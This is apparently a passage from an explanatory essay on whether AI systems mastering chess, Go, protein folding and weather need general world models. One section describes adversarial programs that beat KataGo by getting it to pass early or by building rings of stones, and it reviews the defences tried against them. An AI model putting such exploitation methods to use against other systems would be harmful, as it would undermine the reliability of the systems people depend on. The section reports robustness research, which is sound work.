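For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Now suppose that a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time, and an observer wants to learn that figure from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

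- push the door ten times, coming back to the same spot each time, and have it open at most r times;
- do the same, but have it open more than r times.

The two options start with different actions, such as a step left or right, so the robot's first move shows which one it is pursuing. After that, it can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which option is more likely to come true.

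When r is 2, the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice, so the second option is better. When r is 3, the door has a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so the first option is better. The observer sees the robot switch at three out of ten and estimates that the door has a 30% chance of opening on each try. Even a robot whose success rate could be a third below the best possible would have to switch at the same point, because the wrong choice at r = 2 would succeed only 38% of the time.

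Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 7 percentage points for goals of depth 101 and 0.7 points for depth 10,001. So agents that can achieve deeper goals must contain more accurate models. These models may still lack information about rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, the permitted error at depth 101 is nearly five in a thousand, so an agent could satisfy the bound even if its model gave the event zero probability.

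A real agent might do very well on most goals but fail badly at a few, which would violate the regret bound. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for a model to be recovered, at least in very small environments.

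The theorem applies to agents of any design, even one like Block's machine, which stores an action for every goal and history. The observer could extract a world model from that table too. So the theorem guarantees that the policy contains the information needed to predict the environment, but not that the agent reasons with it. Richens and colleagues note that they haven't proved that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. Evidence that an agent does so has to come from experiments on the internals of trained networks.

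### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents need no such model if their goals concern only the state immediately after their next action. To choose between pushing and kicking the door, such an agent needs to know only which is more likely to open it. Its choice would be the same whether the probabilities were 90% and 20% or 2% and 1%. Even if the agent always chooses correctly, an observer can't use its choices to narrow down any one of the probabilities.

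A translation service looks much like a one-step agent, because it receives a text, returns a translation and then stops. One could instead treat each word as a separate action, which would make translation a long task. But the environment would then be the page, and the recovered model would be trivial, predicting only that each word written appears there. The theorem's assumptions would also fail, because a text that only gets longer never returns to an earlier state.

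Both theorems concern the results of an agent's actions. A translator has to work out facts about the people in a novel, which nothing it writes will change. The theorems don't address that kind of knowledge, so they don't show that translators can do without knowledge of the world.

### Random choices and hidden states

Language models usually generate words partly at random, and few real systems can observe the complete state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

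An agent whose choices involve chance must still contain a world model if δ is less than one half. If δ is one half or more, an agent could choose between the observer's two options by tossing a coin. Exactly one option will come true, so the agent would succeed half the time. That is always at least half as good as the best possible agent, but the observer could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

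Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough when the agent is deterministic. The observer could offer the robot a choice between opening the door on the next push and failing on the next three. The probabilities are 30% and 34%, so the three failures are the better choice. If the alternative is instead four failures in a row, its probability is only 24%, so the single success is the better choice. If the robot chooses perfectly, these two choices are enough to show that the door opens between about 28% and 32% of the time.

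The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. To make the right first move, the robot needs to know which option is more likely. After that, it can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, and it will do as well as a robot that can see. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false.

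The result can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. When all states look the same to the agent, it can achieve such goals perfectly without any information about how the world works. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world model an observer could recover in less extreme cases. Those cases are more realistic for many services, because developers can only score what they can see. A translation's score depends on whether it satisfies the judges or matches a reference translation, and both the judges and the reference may be wrong about the uncle.

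### Narrow environments and narrow goals

An agent that can achieve varied goals requiring many steps must contain a model of its own environment, but that environment may be small. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent. A warehouse robot's policy would have to reflect how often its gripper drops a box, but it need not contain any information about chemistry or the weather.

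Narrow goals have a similar effect in a large environment. The observer learned about the sticky door by giving the robot goals that involved it. A robot competent only at those goals needs to contain only the door's probabilities, even if the building has a thousand other rooms.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have a world model. They start from an agent that can already do many things, whereas the argument about translation starts from one task and infers broad cognition. Their theorem would support that argument only if good translation involved something like achieving varied goals across the whole world that texts describe.

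A translator's performance would show what is inside it if the texts contained hidden questions. Suppose a story says that Anna became the school doctor if at least six of ten slices of buttered toast will probably land butter side down when they fall on the floor, and that Boris did otherwise. An observer could raise the number from six until the Spanish translation of "the doctor" changed from *la doctora* to *el doctor*, which would reveal the translator's estimate for toast. The same method would work for any other probability. A translator that got all such texts right would have to contain a very broad world model, but customers hardly ever send such texts.

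## How did machines master chess and Go without general knowledge?

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no chess program would ever beat all human players (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). He expected that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If someone proposed a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

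The best chess programs of the mid-1970s played like good amateurs, so nobody could refute the prediction by experiment. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* calls "a specialized chess computer", beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2014 Hofstadter told a meeting at Google that the prediction had been "dead wrong".

Hofstadter's argument, like the one about translation, is that a particular task must require general cognition because it is difficult. Chess engines show how this reasoning can fail.

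### Search and evaluation

A chess engine must look ahead and evaluate the positions it reaches. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million ways to play the next four moves, counting both sides, and 1.8 billion ways to play the next six. No engine can follow them all to the end of the game, so engines stop at some depth and score the positions there with a formula called an evaluation function. In older engines, programmers wrote this formula by hand, with a pawn worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, plus adjustments for factors such as king safety.

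The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will always choose its best move and that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine. It can skip many lines of play, because one strong reply is enough to rule out a bad move. In the best case, it can reach the same result by examining fewer than 100,000 of the 1.8 billion final positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

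This approach didn't work well for Go. A position often has more than 200 legal moves, and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function, because the value of a stone can depend on stones on the other side of the board. The solution was to train a neural network to evaluate positions.

### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no human games to copy. KataGo, a leading free Go program, extends the same method. Its creator, David Wu, explains the method in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. It is a loop:

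1. A neural network takes a position and produces a policy, which gives a probability to each possible move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search tries out the moves that the policy favours, uses the network to judge the resulting positions, and so finds better moves than the network would have picked alone.
3. The program plays many games against itself, searching before every move.
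4. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its policy is closer to the search's choices and its value is closer to the actual results. The improved network then goes back to the first step.

The search has to divide its time between moves that already look good and moves it has hardly examined. At each position it next explores the move m with the highest

Q(m) + c × P(m) × √N / (1 + N(m)),

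where Q(m) is the average value of the positions it has reached through m, P(m) is the policy's probability for m, N(m) is the number of times it has tried m, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.50, so it scores about 0.57. Move B has a probability of only 0.1, 3 tries and an average of 0.45, but it scores 0.70 because the search has neglected it. The search therefore looks at B. If B's average falls to 0.40 after 20 more tries, its score drops to about 0.45 and the search returns to A.

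AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but what it had learned from self-play made up for the smaller search.

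The learning method was general enough to work for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the chess network couldn't play Go. KataGo is more specialised still. Wu gave it a way to combine information from the whole board in a single layer, because a fight in one corner may depend on another corner. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) mentions further aids, including an input that marks stones the opponent can catch in a common type of chase, and extra training in predicting which player will own each point. With such changes, KataGo learned far more from the same amount of computing. Its networks take up less than a gigabyte.

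### What makes a task closed

Chess and Go are closed tasks, meaning that the input (the board position) and a short set of fixed rules determine the right answer.

The rules of chess and Go are short and exact, so programmers can write a perfect simulator. When the program tries a move in its search, it gets the position that the move would produce on a real board. The simulator also makes training data easy to produce. KataGo's public training run has produced more than 106 million games since November 2020 on volunteers' computers. The rules also determine who won, so nobody has to judge the games.

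Wu points out that even a game's result gives a network little to learn from. Each game provides a lot of information about which moves worked but only one result, so a network learns to predict the winner more slowly than it learns to choose moves. Developers of game programs can fix this by playing more games, but that option isn't available for a diagnostic system because its developers can't create more patients.

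A task can lack some of these features and still suit a narrow system. Programs have beaten professionals at poker, in which players can't see each other's cards, because the simulator and the score are still exact. Translation lacks more of these features, because a translation service could produce billions of its own translations, but no set of rules would determine which were right. A simulator that could settle which uncle a novel means would have to be a large world model.

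A program can reach superhuman performance on a closed task that is too hard to solve completely, because it needs only better estimates than people have. Wu explains in the interview that mathematicians have proved the best play in Go only on boards of about 5 × 5 points. After months of extra training for the 9 × 9 board, KataGo still gave some positions a 70% chance of winning. The result of a position is certain under perfect play, so an estimate of 70% shows that the program hasn't solved that position.

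### What chess networks contain

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network, trained only on its own games, had learned human chess concepts or an alien way of judging positions. They fed the network about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each of many human concepts, such as mobility or a threat to the queen, they fitted a simple linear formula to predict the concept from the activations. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training.

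Many of the concepts were easy to predict from the trained network, though it had never seen a human game. The formulas did much worse early in training, so AlphaZero had learned most of this information rather than simply passing along the board position it was given. The researchers also estimated how much each piece contributed to the network's evaluation of a position. During training, these estimates moved towards the traditional values of 3, 3, 5 and 9 pawns for a knight, bishop, rook and queen.

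This is good evidence that the network has a world model, but only of chess. A formula that can predict king safety from the activations doesn't prove that the network uses king safety to choose its moves. Even if it does, the concept is specific to chess.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network can play chess without search. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million Lichess games, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network rates each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-rated move.

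The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess. It also solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It had far too few weights to store 15 billion answers separately, so it must have learned patterns that apply to new positions.

The network still depended heavily on search, because Stockfish searched to produce every training example. Ruoss and colleagues showed that a network can gain most of the benefit of search during training. Because their network saw only the current position, it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat one and allow a draw. When several winning moves were available, it sometimes switched between them without finishing the game. There is separate evidence that some chess networks learn to look ahead internally, so "without search" describes the program around the network better than the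 network itself.

### A strategy that beats KataGo

KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth a lead of 18.5 points at the start of the deciding game, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

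A much weaker player can beat the Go program KataGo without a handicap with the right trick. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group comes off the board.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses, and it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They then blocked this strategy with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained an adversary again.

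The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring. With the rule about passing but no search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With the rule and 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position examined), which makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 95.7% of games. Without the rule, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games even with ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour a move on good home hardware.

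The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and won more than 90% of his own against a top KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The adversary also beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, though it had never trained against either. Human players have used rings to beat several other programs.

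### Why rings of stones cause trouble

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on an online article, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was then convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to pass running totals along the group. For example, at a stone with one liberty of its own, the network would add that liberty to a count of three from the east and pass a total of four to the west.

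This works for a line of stones or a branching group. In a ring, the total can travel around and include the same liberties again. A ring with eight liberties might seem to have sixteen and look much safer than it is. The correct method is harder to learn because it has to keep track of which points it has already counted.

Wu estimated that such large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of games. KataGo learned from its own games and rarely built rings, so its training data contained few examples of what happens to them. Even unlimited self-play data can leave out a whole class of positions. In terms of the earlier inequality, the share of hard inputs was so small that failing on all of them hardly affected KataGo's average results.

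Some evidence supports this account. When Wu edited positions to break the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded, KataGo's mistake went away. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without, and found a sharp difference in a few parts of the network's 26th layer. Wu was more than 70% confident that the account was broadly right, but a later experiment counts against the part about convolution.

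### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By mid-2023, the original adversary no longer beat the new networks, even when they used only modest search. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against them, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was more of this special training, which newer KataGo networks had received. The second was a nine-round arms race in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer instead of a convolutional network. They found a successful new attack on each.

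| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the arms race | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
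| Transformer network | Ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and after the arms race KataGo rarely lost to attacks it had already met. But training against one kind of ring gave little protection against other kinds that people handle just as easily. The adversary with the 81% win rate also needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the network it beat.

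The transformer result weakens Wu's account. A transformer can combine information from any two points on the board in one layer, so it doesn't need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, yet it also misjudged rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because training a program only against copies of itself does little to make it explore strategies that neither copy uses.

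The attack with a gift of stones depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board, not on a ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rule forbids this. The network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. The rule almost never affects a game, so ignoring it had barely hurt the network's performance in training.

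*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* proposes ResTNet, a newer network that does better against rings. It alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and reduced an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. KataGo switched to transformers in August 2026. Earlier defences also held up against known attacks, so a convincing test of either network would need adversaries trained specifically against it.

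### Would a general reasoner have had the concept?

The reason to think KataGo lacked a concept is that people need so little to understand rings. Someone who knows that a group's liberties are the empty points next to it can count them correctly in any shape, because the definition doesn't depend on shape. KataGo had a substitute that matched this definition in almost every game it had played. Wu says in the interview that people can usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of every variation, and that the problem remains fundamentally unsolved. He also says that adding examples by hand has corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge.

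The comparison is a little unfair to KataGo. Wu notes that people also misread a related shape at first, in which two apparently false safe spaces keep a looping group alive. Nobody can freeze a professional player and play millions of games against the copy, so we don't know what tricks such a search would find. Part of the difference is that a professional can keep learning. After losing to a trick, they could think about it and avoid it in the next game, whereas the frozen KataGo would lose to it again.

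General knowledge would not guarantee robustness either. Tseng and colleagues point out that language models also fail badly on adversarial inputs, despite knowing far more about the world than KataGo. Reasoning from the definition of a liberty in an unfamiliar position, which is the transfer half of general cognition, would have helped KataGo more than knowledge of unrelated subjects such as chemistry, which would have made no difference.

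KataGo is therefore superhuman on average but subhuman on some inputs. If "superhuman" means playing at least as well as a person in every position, none of the convolutional or transformer programs that Tseng and colleagues attacked is superhuman, even in a closed game like Go.

### General-purpose models at the chessboard

If broad knowledge and reasoning were the main requirements for chess, general-purpose language models should be good at it. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten of the leading models as of February 2026, from five companies, play chess against each other. The models received the position as text and could not use a chess engine or any other tool.

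Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the strongest, gradually building an advantage that usually won them the endgame. Others were far behind, including Grok 4, which was rated 773 on the benchmark's scale. According to Stockfish's analysis, the positions of DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude 4.5 models got steadily worse as their games went on. The test also counted how often each model had to retry after choosing an illegal move or writing a move incorrectly, errors that chess engines don't make. All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers added a version with other openings to see how the models would adapt.

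These results show that in early 2026 a model could have far more general knowledge than Deep Blue and still need a referee to enforce the rules. Newer general-purpose models have since appeared, so the results don't show how well the best ones play now. With access to a computer, such a model could play superhuman chess the way people already can, by running a narrow tool such as Stockfish.

### What Ngo and Yudkowsky make of the record

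In a 2021 written exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for early warnings about advanced AI, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that several "grand challenges" had been solved by systems much less general than people had expected. The algorithm that mastered chess was nearly useless for real-world tasks. Go required a more flexible learning method, but the resulting programs still couldn't do anything else. Ngo put StarCraft, Dota and protein folding in the same group. He expected the trend to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many types of scientific research.

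Yudkowsky agreed with part of this. He could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before AI became powerful enough to end the world. But he thought designing molecular machinery was a different order of problem. He also insisted that limited systems could pass only restricted versions of the Turing test. In an unrestricted test, the judge might itself be a general AI, and the machine would need all of that judge's abilities to impersonate another such AI.

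Ngo's examples are a biased sample of hard tasks. Chess, Go, StarCraft and Dota all come with a simulator and a score, and people chose them as challenges partly because they were easy to run and evaluate. These games show that experts can badly overestimate how much general intelligence a hard task needs, as Hofstadter did. They are much weaker evidence about office work or science, where there may be no simulator and knowledge from outside the task can change the right answer.

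Ngo's account of learning allows for this difference. He described a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. To store more and more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually develops a model of that world. On this view, chess systems are narrow because the patterns they learned were all about chess. Yudkowsky replied that someone could believe in such a spectrum and still doubt whether networks like GPT-3 would ever get as far along it as humans.

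AI has since become very strong at mathematics and programming, two of the fields Ngo named. But the strongest systems in both are mostly general-purpose language models, which can also translate a novel or discuss poetry. They fit Hofstadter's picture of a machine with wide interests quite well, except that they may be much worse at chess than a program that only plays chess.

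## Do protein and weather models need to understand physics?

Protein folding, another problem on Ngo's list, differs from chess in that a program can't generate its own correct examples to learn from. Proteins obey the laws of physics as strictly as chess pieces obey their rules, but nobody can simulate proteins, or the weather, both quickly and exactly. Developers instead trained neural networks on records of real proteins and past weather, and the networks now often beat methods based on physical equations. They might have learned the physics, or patterns that usually give the same answer.

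### Clues from evolution

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, that folds into a shape its function depends on. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021, laboratories had determined the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, while biologists knew the amino acid sequences of billions. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone is the best-known part of the protein-folding problem.

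In principle, physics can be used to predict a protein's shape, because the chain tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. But accurate energy formulas are hard to write and slow to compute, and there are far too many shapes to try. If each of 100 links could bend in only three ways, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. According to *Starting at Go*, a history of the problem, researchers had begun turning from physics alone to statistical clues from evolution by around 2010.

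Suppose that positions 20 and 85 touch in a folded protein. If a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at position 20, the protein may stop working unless a smaller one replaces its neighbour at position 85. Across thousands of species, large amino acids at one position will tend to occur with small ones at the other. A statistician could infer from this pattern that the two positions touch, without knowing anything about the forces between them.

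### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, combines these clues as follows:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, so that matching positions fall in the same column. It can also look up known structures of related proteins.
2. A neural network builds a pair representation, which is a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain. Each entry is a list of numbers about how the two are placed relative to each other.
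3. The network updates this table 48 times. If two columns of the alignment vary together, that changes the entry for the pair. The network also compares entries in threes, because distances must be consistent: if A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)
4. A second part of the network, the structure module, starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and turns each one separately to build a shape that fits the table.
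5. The program feeds the result back through the network three more times, and gives a confidence score for each amino acid.

The design contains a lot of geometry but no formula for the forces between atoms. A conventional physics program adjusts the bonds at the end, which removes some impossible details but doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The system's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. On 3,144 later proteins with no close relative among the training structures, its median error was 1.46 ångströms, so the network wasn't simply retrieving structures it had seen.

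AlphaFold 2 depended on related protein sequences. Its accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, while increasing the number beyond 100 made little difference. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases, most CASP14 predictions hardly changed, but a few became much worse.

### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main changes. The network processes the alignment much less, and a diffusion model replaces the structure module. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to the atoms' positions and having the network recover the originals. To make a prediction, the model starts from random positions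 and removes the noise in stages.

AlphaFold 3 beat strong specialised tools in all but one of the categories that Abramson and colleagues tested, and improved on its predecessor even for single proteins. Breadth within the domain may therefore have helped, although the design also changed. The exception was RNA, where AlphaFold 3 did worse than the best entry in a 2022 contest, which had help from human experts. AlphaFold 3 also made some errors that a chemist would notice, such as overlapping atoms, and it got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of cases on one benchmark.

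In February 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the protein–drug complexes least like the training data, and that it estimated binding strength better than leading physics-based methods. IsoDDE is proprietary, and *Scientific American* reported that scientists building open tools could only guess how it works. In May, the research institute Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, built on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences instead of human text. Biohub used it to predict 1.1 billion structures. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) quotes the computational biologist Martin Steinegger, whose main question was how well ESMFold2 would do on proteins very different from known ones.

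By August DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, had called structure prediction "largely solved" in 2020, but he said in Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that many related problems remained. These include how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. Researchers have used both problems to test what the networks have learned.

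### A learned energy function

The best evidence that AlphaFold 2 learned some physics comes from Roney and Ovchinnikov's *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022). They proposed that the network contains something like an energy function, which scores how well a shape suits a sequence. On their account, the network needs related sequences only to find roughly the right starting shape, which it can then refine using this function.

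To test this, they took 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys (candidate structures of varying quality). They gave AlphaFold 2 the protein's sequence and one decoy as a suggested structure, with no related sequences. They scored the decoy by combining the network's confidence with how closely its output matched the decoy. If the network had learned only correlated mutations, these scores should have been of little use.

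The scores had an average correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A neural network designed for this job reached 0.831, and Rosetta, a hand-written energy function, reached 0.760. AlphaFold 2 could recognise good structures that it couldn't find by itself. When it had neither related sequences nor a decoy, its own predictions averaged only 0.408 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

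Memorised structures can't easily explain the whole result, because the method also beat every rival on the CASP14 proteins, which were new to the network. But Roney and Ovchinnikov don't claim that the score is a physical energy. They use "energy" for any function that is best near the true structure and roughly tracks how likely a shape is. A network could acquire such a function by learning what folded proteins usually look like.

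### Binding sites that should no longer bind

One way to test whether a model has learned physics or just familiar patterns is to change the physics while leaving most of the pattern alone. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, starting with CDK2, an enzyme that holds the fuel molecule ATP in a pocket. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help keep it there. The researchers tried three different ways of altering all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, and had AlphaFold 3 and three similar models predict where ATP would go. They also ran physics simulations to check whether ATP should still bind.

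| Change to the 11 amino acids | Share of simulation with ATP bound |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% |
| Replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% |
| Replaced with amino acids of opposite size and polarity | 0% |

All four models left ATP in place after the glycine change, which the simulation suggests may be partly right. The other two changes are clearer tests. When the pocket was filled with phenylalanine, two models still placed ATP entirely inside it, and the other two moved ATP but kept it near the old site. With opposite amino acids, all four placed ATP in the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. Three of the four models also kept a drug-like molecule in place in another enzyme, MEK1, whose structure was not in their training data.

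Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 alone on 285 protein complexes, making the same three kinds of change. After each kind of change, more than half of the predictions that had been correct for the original protein stayed the same. Filtering for high-confidence predictions didn't solve the problem, since 78% of these had the molecule in its true position before any change and 42% to 52% still had it there afterwards.

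The likely reason is that changing 11 amino acids in a chain of about 300 hardly affects the search for related sequences, so the network gets almost the same alignment, which still indicates a protein that binds ATP. The models' predictions did reflect some physics. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with increasingly positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and one other model eventually moved the molecule partly out of the pocket, although real electric repulsion would have acted from the first positive charge.

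Larger changes to the sequence gave similar results. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, mutated 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage. With 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. Naturally related proteins can differ this much and still share a fold, but evolution has filtered out the mutations that would ruin it. Feldman and colleagues compared the predictions only with AlphaFold 3's earlier ones, so they don't know what shape, if any, the mutants would take. The predictions of ESMFold, an older relative of ESMFold2 that uses no alignment, changed after far fewer mutations.

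### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two very different folds, for example when they bind to another molecule. A model that had learned the underlying energies should find both. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 such proteins, most of which had probably been in the training data in both forms. Several versions of AlphaFold made more than 280,000 predictions but produced both folds for only 32 of the proteins. For seven proteins outside the training data, AlphaFold found the alternative fold of only one. A newer sampling method has found the missing fold of another, so some of these failures may come from how the predictions were sampled rather than from the model itself.

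That excuse doesn't apply to a further test, in which the researchers supplied both folds and used Roney and Ovchinnikov's approach to choose the one with lower energy. It was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The earlier test had mostly required telling good structures from bad ones, which can be done with just a sense of what proteins usually look like. In this test both structures were real, so only their energies could distinguish them.

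One example is RfaH, a bacterial protein whose tail forms spirals, called helices, when the protein is at rest and flat sheets when it is active. When biologists produce the tail by itself, it folds into sheets. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the tail's sequence, with no related sequences, and it predicted helices in all 25 attempts. The helical form was probably in its training data, so the network seems to have reproduced a memorized shape even though the rest of the protein, which holds the tail in that shape, was missing.

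Antibodies and their targets don't evolve together in a way that leaves correlated mutations, so Abramson and colleagues took AlphaFold 3's progress on antibody complexes as a sign that it could model chemistry and physics without such mutations. But *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* found that AlphaFold 3 scored significantly higher when its training data included a similar complex. IsoDDE's reported gains on unfamiliar complexes suggest that later models generalise better, though Isomorphic Labs' announcement includes no results for altered binding sites or a general test on fold-switching proteins.

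### How a weather model moves forward in time

Conventional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for the motion of the air, a few minutes at a time. A machine-learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, works like this:

1. It represents the atmosphere as 227 numbers at each of about a million points around the globe, including temperature, wind and humidity at 37 heights.
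2. The network takes the current state and the state six hours earlier, and predicts how every number will change over the next six hours.
3. The program adds these changes to the current state, treats the result as the new current state and repeats. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

DeepMind trained GraphCast on weather from 1979 to 2017, adjusting its weights to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the actual weather. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that newer AI models also often beat physics-based forecasts on such overall measures.

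Physics still entered through the training data. The data came from the European Centre's hourly reconstruction of the atmosphere since 1979, which uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. GraphCast depended on that model the way the chess network without search depended on Stockfish.

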